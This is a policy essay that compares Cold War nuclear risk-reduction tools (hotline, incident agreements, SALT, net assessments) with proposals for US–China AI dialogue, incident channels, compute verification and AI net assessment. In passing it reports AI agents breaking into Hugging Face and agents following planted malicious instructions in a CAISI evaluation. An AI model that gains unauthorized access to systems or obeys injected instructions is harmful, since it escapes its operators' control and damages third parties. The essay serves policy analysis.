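During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. The hotline set up afterwards was a teleprinter, because written text is harder to mistranslate than speech. Its first serious use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Soviet ships nearby might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Leaders used the line again during the 1971 war in South Asia and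 the 1973 war in the Middle East.

There is much less evidence that governments used the duty to report accidents. Each government decides for itself whether an event "could create a risk" of war, and one that has just suffered an embarrassing failure has a strong incentive to decide that it couldn't. After newspapers reported the American false alarm of November 1979, Brezhnev complained to Carter in a letter, which the Americans resented. Communication went better after the 1986 accident aboard the Soviet submarine K-219, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, quickly sent word to Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Soviet silence about Chernobyl had hurt him badly a few months earlier.

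The agreement on incidents at sea has the best record. American and Soviet captains had for years steered at each other's ships to force them to turn away, and a collision in 1967 had damaged an American destroyer. The two countries signed the agreement in 1972, about two weeks after the United States had mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, where Soviet ships were unloading. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents then became much less common, though they did not stop. During the Middle East war of 1973, Soviet ships again trained their weapons on American ones. He gave much of the credit to the practical way the navies ran the agreement, with officers handling complaints themselves, away from the press. Both navies also stood to lose ships and sailors in a collision.

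The risk reduction centres opened in 1988. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted places where Americans and Soviets could manage a crisis together, but the two governments settled for exchanging standard forms. Later treaties relied on these forms. Under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 but said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The treaty's limits expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

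### Whether the limits achieved anything

Sceptics complained that SALT's counting rules distorted the competition. Limiting launchers gave both sides a reason to put more warheads on each one, and the Soviet Union's large missiles had the most room for extra warheads. Senator Henry Jackson, who disliked the unequal totals in the 1972 agreement, persuaded Congress to ask for equal numbers in any later treaty. President Ford secured an equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers at Vladivostok, but equal launcher totals could still hide a large gap in throw-weight or warheads.

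The second complaint was that the Soviet build-up went on regardless. Soviet strategic warheads roughly tripled between 1972 and the early 1980s. Harold Brown, who supported arms control, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued more harshly in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on anything important, and that friendlier states don't need it.

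Defenders replied that nearly all of this building was legal. SALT had never banned better missiles, and the number of American warheads also more than doubled during the 1970s. They said the Soviet buildup should be compared with what the Soviet Union would have built without limits. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, capped the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, at ten warheads, although American officials thought it could carry 20 or more. Across 308 missiles, the cap allowed 3,080 warheads instead of at least 6,160. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries largely kept to it until 1986.

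SALT II also dealt more sensibly with what satellites could not see. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. At two bases in Ukraine, silos with and without MIRVed missiles looked too much alike, so the Soviet Union agreed to count all of the missiles there as MIRVed. Such rules overstate a country's force, but they leave it very little to gain by cheating.

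The sceptics were mostly right about offensive weapons in the 1970s but wrong about missile defence, where a limit that suited both sides lasted 30 years. Later events also undermined their pessimism about Soviet policy. The 1976 review that Rumsfeld forwarded described a significant favourable change in that policy as unlikely "even with changes in Soviet leadership". Eleven years later Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, twice as many as the United States, and admitted inspectors. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons from their warheads.

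### The US–China dialogue on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China took a step that resembles the hotline. Teams under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks that month, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two texts are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese wrote "AI". According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said two days later that it was ready to continue talking but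 wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules.

Neither text defines "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line.

On 10 November Bessent described plans to compare ways of testing models before release and to create a direct line for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump returned to Washington and announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what these would be or when negotiations would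 start.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding is in none of the written statements from the talks. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The understanding leaves more ambiguity than there was at the start of the SS-19 dispute. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, and neither government has explained how it would check on the other.

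The two governments continued to compete while they negotiated. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither appeared to have published an account of that meeting or announced that the incident channel was open.

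The officials who negotiate tariffs also lead the dialogue, and preparations for it run through the trade talks. This gives it access to people with power, but either side could suspend it over a trade dispute. The incidents-at-sea agreement survived years of poor relations partly because the two navies ran it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that deals with the companies themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

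Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for keeping its models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

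These dates make the accord easier to judge than it was in September, since anyone can check in January whether six auditors exist. It is harder to tell how much an auditor can do. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and nothing CNA lists requires the auditor to publish anything or the company to report an incident to the government. The accord also doesn't limit what the companies build, and no Chinese company has signed it.

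### What outsiders could count in AI

Chips are the closest thing in AI to missile silos. A handful of factories make the advanced ones, a leading model needs tens of thousands of them, and the data centres that hold them use enough electricity and cooling to show up in satellite images. Analysts can estimate how large a training run must be for outsiders to notice it. The table assumes a 100-day run on chips like Nvidia's H100, each of which might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

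| Size of training run (operations) | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The largest training runs of 2025 were above 10²⁶ operations, and the sites that host runs of that size are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ would fit in part of an ordinary office building. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to stop the race to superhuman AI, proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. To enforce it, they would have governments register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about two servers. They set the limit low because they fear that better methods will make small runs dangerous, but a limit that low is very hard to check.

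Better methods would also gradually weaken a looser limit on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of almost three a year. At a factor of three, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Limits on missile silos did not have this problem, because a silo built in 1972 still held one missile in 1976.

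Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by looking at a data centre, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a sealed record of their training as it proceeds. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the record on computers that both sides trust. If the results matched, the chips probably did what the developer claimed. If 5 percent of the parts were false, checking 60 would find at least one false part about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method does not cover chips that the developer never declared.

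In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six partly independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

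Fujimoto and Benz are less hopeful. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as a neutron count. AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful tendency in advance, and the methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince every expert. The two papers partly address different questions, since Baker's group ask whether outsiders could confirm how much computing a developer did and for what purpose, which looks difficult but possible. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with confirming that the resulting system is safe, which nobody can do at present.

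A treaty on training runs could therefore repeat the mistake of the 1972 SALT I agreement. Negotiators would limit what they could see, and developers would put their effort into improvements hidden from negotiators, such as better training methods or running thousands of copies of a finished model for longer. The MIRV talks also suggest that a limit on a dangerous ability is easiest to agree on before anyone has it, and that the country closest to having it will be the least interested in a limit.

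### Why notification may come first

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. An incident channel requires much less of the American and Chinese governments. They don't have to give up any chips, reveal who is ahead, or agree on how to measure the balance. Each also gains from the other's honesty. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a badly run test, Chinese officials could easily take it for an attack, and Washington would want a quick way to tell them otherwise.

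Even an incident channel would require domestic reporting rules first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He expected an agent's unauthorized access to the other country's systems to be one likely trigger. Chan thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital.

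Triolo's threshold seems better. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a test based on harm might not have covered it, yet an intrusion by hundreds of coordinated agents is the kind of event a foreign government would misread. The 1971 agreement's test, the risk of war, was right in principle, but each side decided alone whether an event met it. A short list of events that always require a call would make it harder for a government to stay silent out of embarrassment.

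Giving notice quickly will be hard whatever the list includes. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and a government cannot report what its companies have not noticed. A late notice is also less believable, because a government caught carrying out a deliberate attack would also blame a runaway agent. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was credible largely because it came before Soviet commanders had to decide what the aircraft were doing. An early warning about AI could earn similar trust if it included something the other side could use immediately, such as the addresses of the computers involved and how to block them.

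The channel also needs regular use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Staff who exchange a form every week will know whether the line works and who is on the other end. The two governments could start by exchanging notices of large tests that send agents onto the open internet, much as the risk reduction centres started with notices of missile launches. They could add a yearly closed meeting of engineers to review incidents, as the navies did.

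Notification would not slow the race. By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had the hotline, the accidents agreement, the incidents-at-sea agreement and the risk reduction centres, and each still had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. A government worried mainly about misreading can get most of what it wants from a good incident channel, but one worried about what the most advanced systems will do will still need limits, along with the verification tools that Baker's group found were unfinished.

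## Combining the findings in one assessment

A president choosing between more missiles, better locks on weapons and a treaty needs to know how each would change the overall danger. Several American reviews tried to assess the parts of the nuclear problem together, and President Jimmy Carter's 1977 review was among the broadest. Its staff considered forces, war damage, command systems and arms control, but nobody had asked them about accidents.

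### Carter's review of 1977

Carter ordered the review on 18 February 1977, four weeks after taking office, in the White House's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC-10* (1977), usually called PRM-10. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist on the National Security Council staff, ran one half, a net assessment of the whole competition with the Soviet Union. The Defense Department did the other half, a study of military strategy and forces. Carter sent the order to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but left out the agency that ran the weapons laboratories, as Kissinger had in 1973.

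Zbigniew Brzezinski signed the detailed instructions, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published in *Terms of Reference*. He asked for net assessments of six regions and at least five topics, including strategic nuclear forces. Each assessment had to cover how opponents judged their own strengths and weaknesses, and how American choices would affect both sides' capabilities over the next ten years. The Defense Department was to examine at least eight kinds of conflict, from a full nuclear exchange to a war in Korea without Soviet troops, and compare how well each side could command its forces. It also had to weigh what each strategy would mean for arms control. The instructions do not mention accidents or unauthorized use.

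Their first paragraph partly explains why. In it, Brzezinski acknowledged that relations with rivals involved some cooperation, but told the staff to concentrate on "competition, opposition, and hostility". In April, Huntington's *PRM/NSC-10 Comprehensive Net Assessment Interim Report* (1977) listed the five most important threats, all of them deliberate actions by an opponent: strategic attack, the use of nuclear forces for political pressure, conventional forces, covert operations and economic pressure.

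The State Department objected to this emphasis. Before a committee meeting on 7 July, Huntington warned Brzezinski that State officials would again ask for more attention to US-Soviet cooperation (*Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, 1977). He thought that pointing to the review's instructions "should put this to rest once again". The narrow scope was therefore a contested choice, though nothing suggests that the officials had accidents in mind.

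At that meeting the committee came fairly close to a joint judgement, which covered force comparison, damage and control in one short paragraph. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, its members agreed that the two strategic forces were in "relatively stable essential equivalence". They had doubts because Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate, Soviet civil defence might save many lives, and the two countries seemed to have protected their command systems unequally.

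In early August the committee used these findings to draft guidance for Carter. The draft called for forces that would match the Soviet Union's within any SALT agreement, keep a crisis stable and limit the damage if war came. Leslie Gelb of the State Department wanted it to repeat that the United States would not seek the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown doubted that anyone had defined this ability well. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1977), he said some people might deny that the new Mark 12A warhead gave the United States such an ability while insisting that the SS-18 missile gave it to the Soviet Union. The committee accepted Gelb's proposal anyway.

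The two halves of the review were never properly combined. Brzezinski had told the two groups to share their data and analysis. On 17 August, Brown (1977) reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* that the Pentagon group could not use the net assessment because the groups had worked at the same time, with "no systemic interconnect between the two". The Pentagon's eight alternative strategies were therefore not based on an agreed view of the Soviet Union or of national aims. Brown added that comparing how fast each side could build up its forces was a poor guide to who would win. He still valued the review as a starting point, but in July he had told colleagues that the Pentagon's half was no basis for decisions on overall strategy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions and Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1977).

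The full net assessment, dated 29 June 1977, is in the Carter Library and may discuss accidents. Parts of the August record remain classified, and the government's historians found no minutes of the 7 July meeting. But accidents do not appear in the instructions, the list of threats or the committee's conclusions, so any discussion of them probably had little effect.

### What the Pentagon told Congress

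The Secretary of Defense also sent Congress an annual public report that compared American and Soviet forces. The opening section of Brown's *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980* (1979) discussed SALT shortly before the military balance. By late 1986 the report had a chapter called "Threats, Military Balances, and Net Assessment", which survives in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *"Final Coordination" Draft of the FY 1988 Annual Defense Report* (1986).

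The chapter's section on the strategic balance did more than count missiles. It said that deterrence depends on how Soviet leaders judge American forces, whatever Americans think of them. It also compared defences, and argued that forces that looked equal were not, because the Soviet Union had far more bunkers, interceptors and civil defence. It discussed arms control mainly to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. It gave no estimate of deaths and did not mention accidents, false alarms or unauthorized use.

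| Subject | PRM-10 papers, 1977 | Strategic balance section, 1986 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Roughly equal, with doubts about Soviet accuracy | Soviet programmes larger, but American forces sufficient for now |
| Damage | One option: be able to destroy 70 percent of the resources the Soviet economy would need to recover | An "unacceptable cost", without figures |
| Accidents and unauthorized use | Not in the instructions, list of threats or conclusions | Not mentioned |
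| Command and control | Unequal protection noted as an uncertainty | American system described as able to survive an attack |
| Arms control | One test of each strategy | Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty |

The annual report also helped make the case for the Pentagon's budget, so the officials who wrote it had little reason to dwell on the danger from American weapons. The instructions to officials reviewing the draft included a sample comment to show the correct format. The sample proposed deleting a phrase about not threatening the Soviet Union with a disarming first strike, because the phrase would help people who associated accurate missiles with such a strike. The comment may have been invented, but whoever wrote it evidently expected officials to edit the report with a political argument in mind.

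A joint assessment would have had to weigh the military value of the Air Force's round-the-clock bomber flights against the risk of an accident. Suppose the flights guaranteed that 12 more bombers would survive a surprise attack, but added one chance in 2,000 a year of an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1961, when the United States had few missile submarines at sea, a president might have accepted that risk. By 1968, submarines could have delivered hundreds of warheads after any attack, so the 12 bombers would have mattered much less. An analyst would have had to study both the nuclear balance and accidents to advise a president on when to stop the flights.

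### The bomber and missile gaps

Leaders act on assessments and rivals react to those actions, so an estimate can help bring about the threat it predicts. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, raised this problem in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, part of a CIA retrospective on the agency's Soviet work. He observed that estimators almost always treated the Soviet threat as a fixed fact to discover, and seldom considered that their own estimates could shape American policy and, through it, the size and nature of the threat.

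The "bomber gap" came first. From 1955 to 1957 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. The estimators had too little information about Soviet factories and guessed at what the Soviet military would want. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped the CIA correct the error by 1958. By then there had been a public outcry, and Congress had voted extra money for B-52s.

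The "missile gap" was a worse overestimate. The first estimates of when the Soviet Union would have working ICBMs were fairly accurate. Then, in the second half of 1957, it tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December the agencies estimated that it could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when it actually had four. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence was still predicting as many as 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached only in 1971.

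Analysts could read the same evidence in opposite ways. When Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

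Garthoff also explains why the errors tended to be overestimates. Estimators thought that underrating the threat might lead to defeat, while overrating it would only mean spending too much on defence. That would be sensible if the rival did not respond. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each always assumes the other has 50 percent more than it really does and builds to match. The first country builds up to 150. The second sees 150, assumes 225 and builds up to that number. After each has built up twice, they have about 340 and 510 missiles. An estimator who had warned at the start that the rival would soon have 300 would seem to have been right, even though the overestimates caused the buildup.

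The evidence for the American half of this loop is fairly good. Huntington noted in his interim report that the Kennedy administration's strategic review of 1961–62 led to a rapid build-up of ICBMs, even though satellites had by then disproved the missile gap that had helped justify a build-up. The Soviet half is harder to show. Many historians think American superiority was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, but Garthoff makes a general point and does not identify a Soviet programme that either gap caused. Marshall's emphasis on Soviet organisations and Hines's on Soviet factories suggest that much of the later Soviet build-up would have happened anyway.

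Accident estimates can have the opposite effect. If officials fit better switches because of a frightening study, fewer accidents follow and the study looks exaggerated. An assessor can guard against both mistakes by making conditional forecasts, such as how many missiles the rival will have if the United States builds 500 more and how many if it doesn't. Brzezinski asked for something close to this in his 1977 instructions.

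### A worked case for AI

Consider two AI developers, A and B, and an assessor who advises A. Let a safe win by A be worth 100 to A, a safe win by B 40, and a loss of control 0. If A works carefully, it has a 60 percent chance of being first, and there is a 5 percent chance that control fails, whoever is first. If A sprints, its chance of being first rises to 75 percent, but the chance of failure rises to 20 percent. In either case:

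value to A = chance that control holds × (chance A is first × 100 + chance B is first × 40)

Working carefully: 0.95 × (0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 40) = 72.2

Sprinting: 0.80 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40) = 68

A should therefore work carefully. Careful work is worth 72.2, and sprinting would be worth 85 if control never failed, so the two are equal when sprinting has about a 15 percent chance of failure (1 − 72.2 ÷ 85).

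Now suppose A's leaders think a safe win by B is worth nothing to them. Careful work is then worth 57 and sprinting 60, so they should sprint. The computing power, the models and the probabilities are the same, and only the leaders' opinion of B has changed.

| Value to A of a safe win by B | Highest failure risk at which sprinting pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 40 | 15% |
| 80 | 8% |
| 100 | 5% |

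In the last row, A does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to accept more risk than careful work involves. With the original 20 percent risk, the two choices are equal when B's win is worth about 17.

Better information about who is ahead would help less than one might expect. With B's win valued at 40 and a 20 percent failure risk, sprinting would be worthwhile only if it raised A's chance of being first to about 84 percent instead of 75. Whether A should sprint depends more on how bad it would be for B to win and how much haste adds to the risk of losing control. Chip counts and test scores cannot settle either question. The first is a political judgement about the rival, and the second requires good evidence about A's own safety work, which nobody has yet.

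The case also leaves out B's response, a central concern of the race models. If B sees A sprinting and speeds up too, A's chance of being first might fall back to 60 percent while the failure risk stays at 20 percent. Sprinting is then worth only 60.8 to A, or 48 if A places no value on B's win, both well below the value of careful work at the start. A false report that B was already sprinting could therefore do the same harm as the missile gap by persuading A to begin a sprint that B then has to match.

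### Proposals for AI net assessment

American officials and legislators have already proposed net assessments of AI, though mostly to find out who is winning. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare the United States with its rivals in AI and other important technologies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the task of assessing American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition.

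That September, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The evaluation therefore compared control as well as capability, which the nuclear indices never did. But it tested whether outsiders could hijack released models, so it could not show whether developers in either country would keep control of a more capable system they had not yet released.

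Some people who study catastrophic risk want a broader version. They would examine what motivates each laboratory and who makes its decisions, and would track progress in understanding models as well as in building them. They would also ask early whether the competition could be limited or avoided. This approach pays more attention to shared danger than a study of competitiveness does, but it still does not give the assessor a way to weigh a higher chance of winning against a higher chance of losing control, which is the choice in the worked case.

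All of these proposals depend on data that different organizations hold. Marshall's office could get its figures from other parts of the government. For AI, intelligence agencies know most about foreign laboratories, while private developers have the records of their own tests and failures. A developer may fear that a regulator will use those records against it, or that a leak will show rivals what its models can do.

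Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally does not use the reports to punish anyone. A body without enforcement powers could similarly collect reports of AI incidents and the number of runs, then give the assessor incident rates instead of raw logs. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord could check that the reports were complete.

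Data on the rival's controls would remain the weakest part of the assessment. In the worked case, suppose the risk of failure is 5 percent if A is first after working carefully, 20 percent if A is first after sprinting, and 30 percent if B is first. Careful work is then worth 68.2 to A and sprinting 67, nearly a tie. A guess about B's risk could decide which option looks better, and an intelligence agency that prefers to err on the side of alarm would tend to guess high. An assessor should therefore give a range for B's risk and state whether A's best choice changes within it.

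The Pentagon group working on PRM-10 had to finish without the net assessment. To avoid a similar gap, an assessor of AI should complete the estimates of control first and give them to whoever compares the laboratories' speed, because the fastest schedule may be impossible to follow safely.

### The practices side by side

| Practice | Question | Evidence needed | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
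| Listing the dangers | Who could be harmed, and does it take a rival? | Every route to harm, including storage and testing | Later work ignores any danger missing from the list |
| Comparing forces | Who is ahead, and at what? | Numbers, accuracy and reliability; for AI, computing power and test results | The choice of measure can decide the leader, and caution looks like weakness |
| Estimating damage | What would the worst outcome do to each side? | Measured effects, and scenarios that vary the main assumptions | Totals omit harm that is hard to model, such as fire |
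| Judging who gains by moving first | Is it better to act now or wait? | What each side would lose by going first and by going second | The result can depend on an assumed dislike of the rival |
| Estimating accidents | How likely is harm that nobody ordered? | Failures, near misses and the number of chances to fail | A clean record may come from older, safer conditions |
| Examining control | Who can start a dangerous action, and who can stop it? | Exercises, incident timelines and past decisions to stop | Written rules may differ from what people do |
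| Checking the rival's view | What does the rival fear and expect? | The rival's own methods, internal orders and costly decisions | Analysts assume the rival thinks as they do, or the opposite |
| Negotiating limits | What can both sides check? | Things that satellites, sensors or inspectors can count | Competition moves to whatever nobody can count |
| Combining the findings | Which choice leaves us safest and best off? | All of the above on shared assumptions, with a stated value for the rival's success | A single figure conceals the judgements behind it, and acting on it changes the rival |
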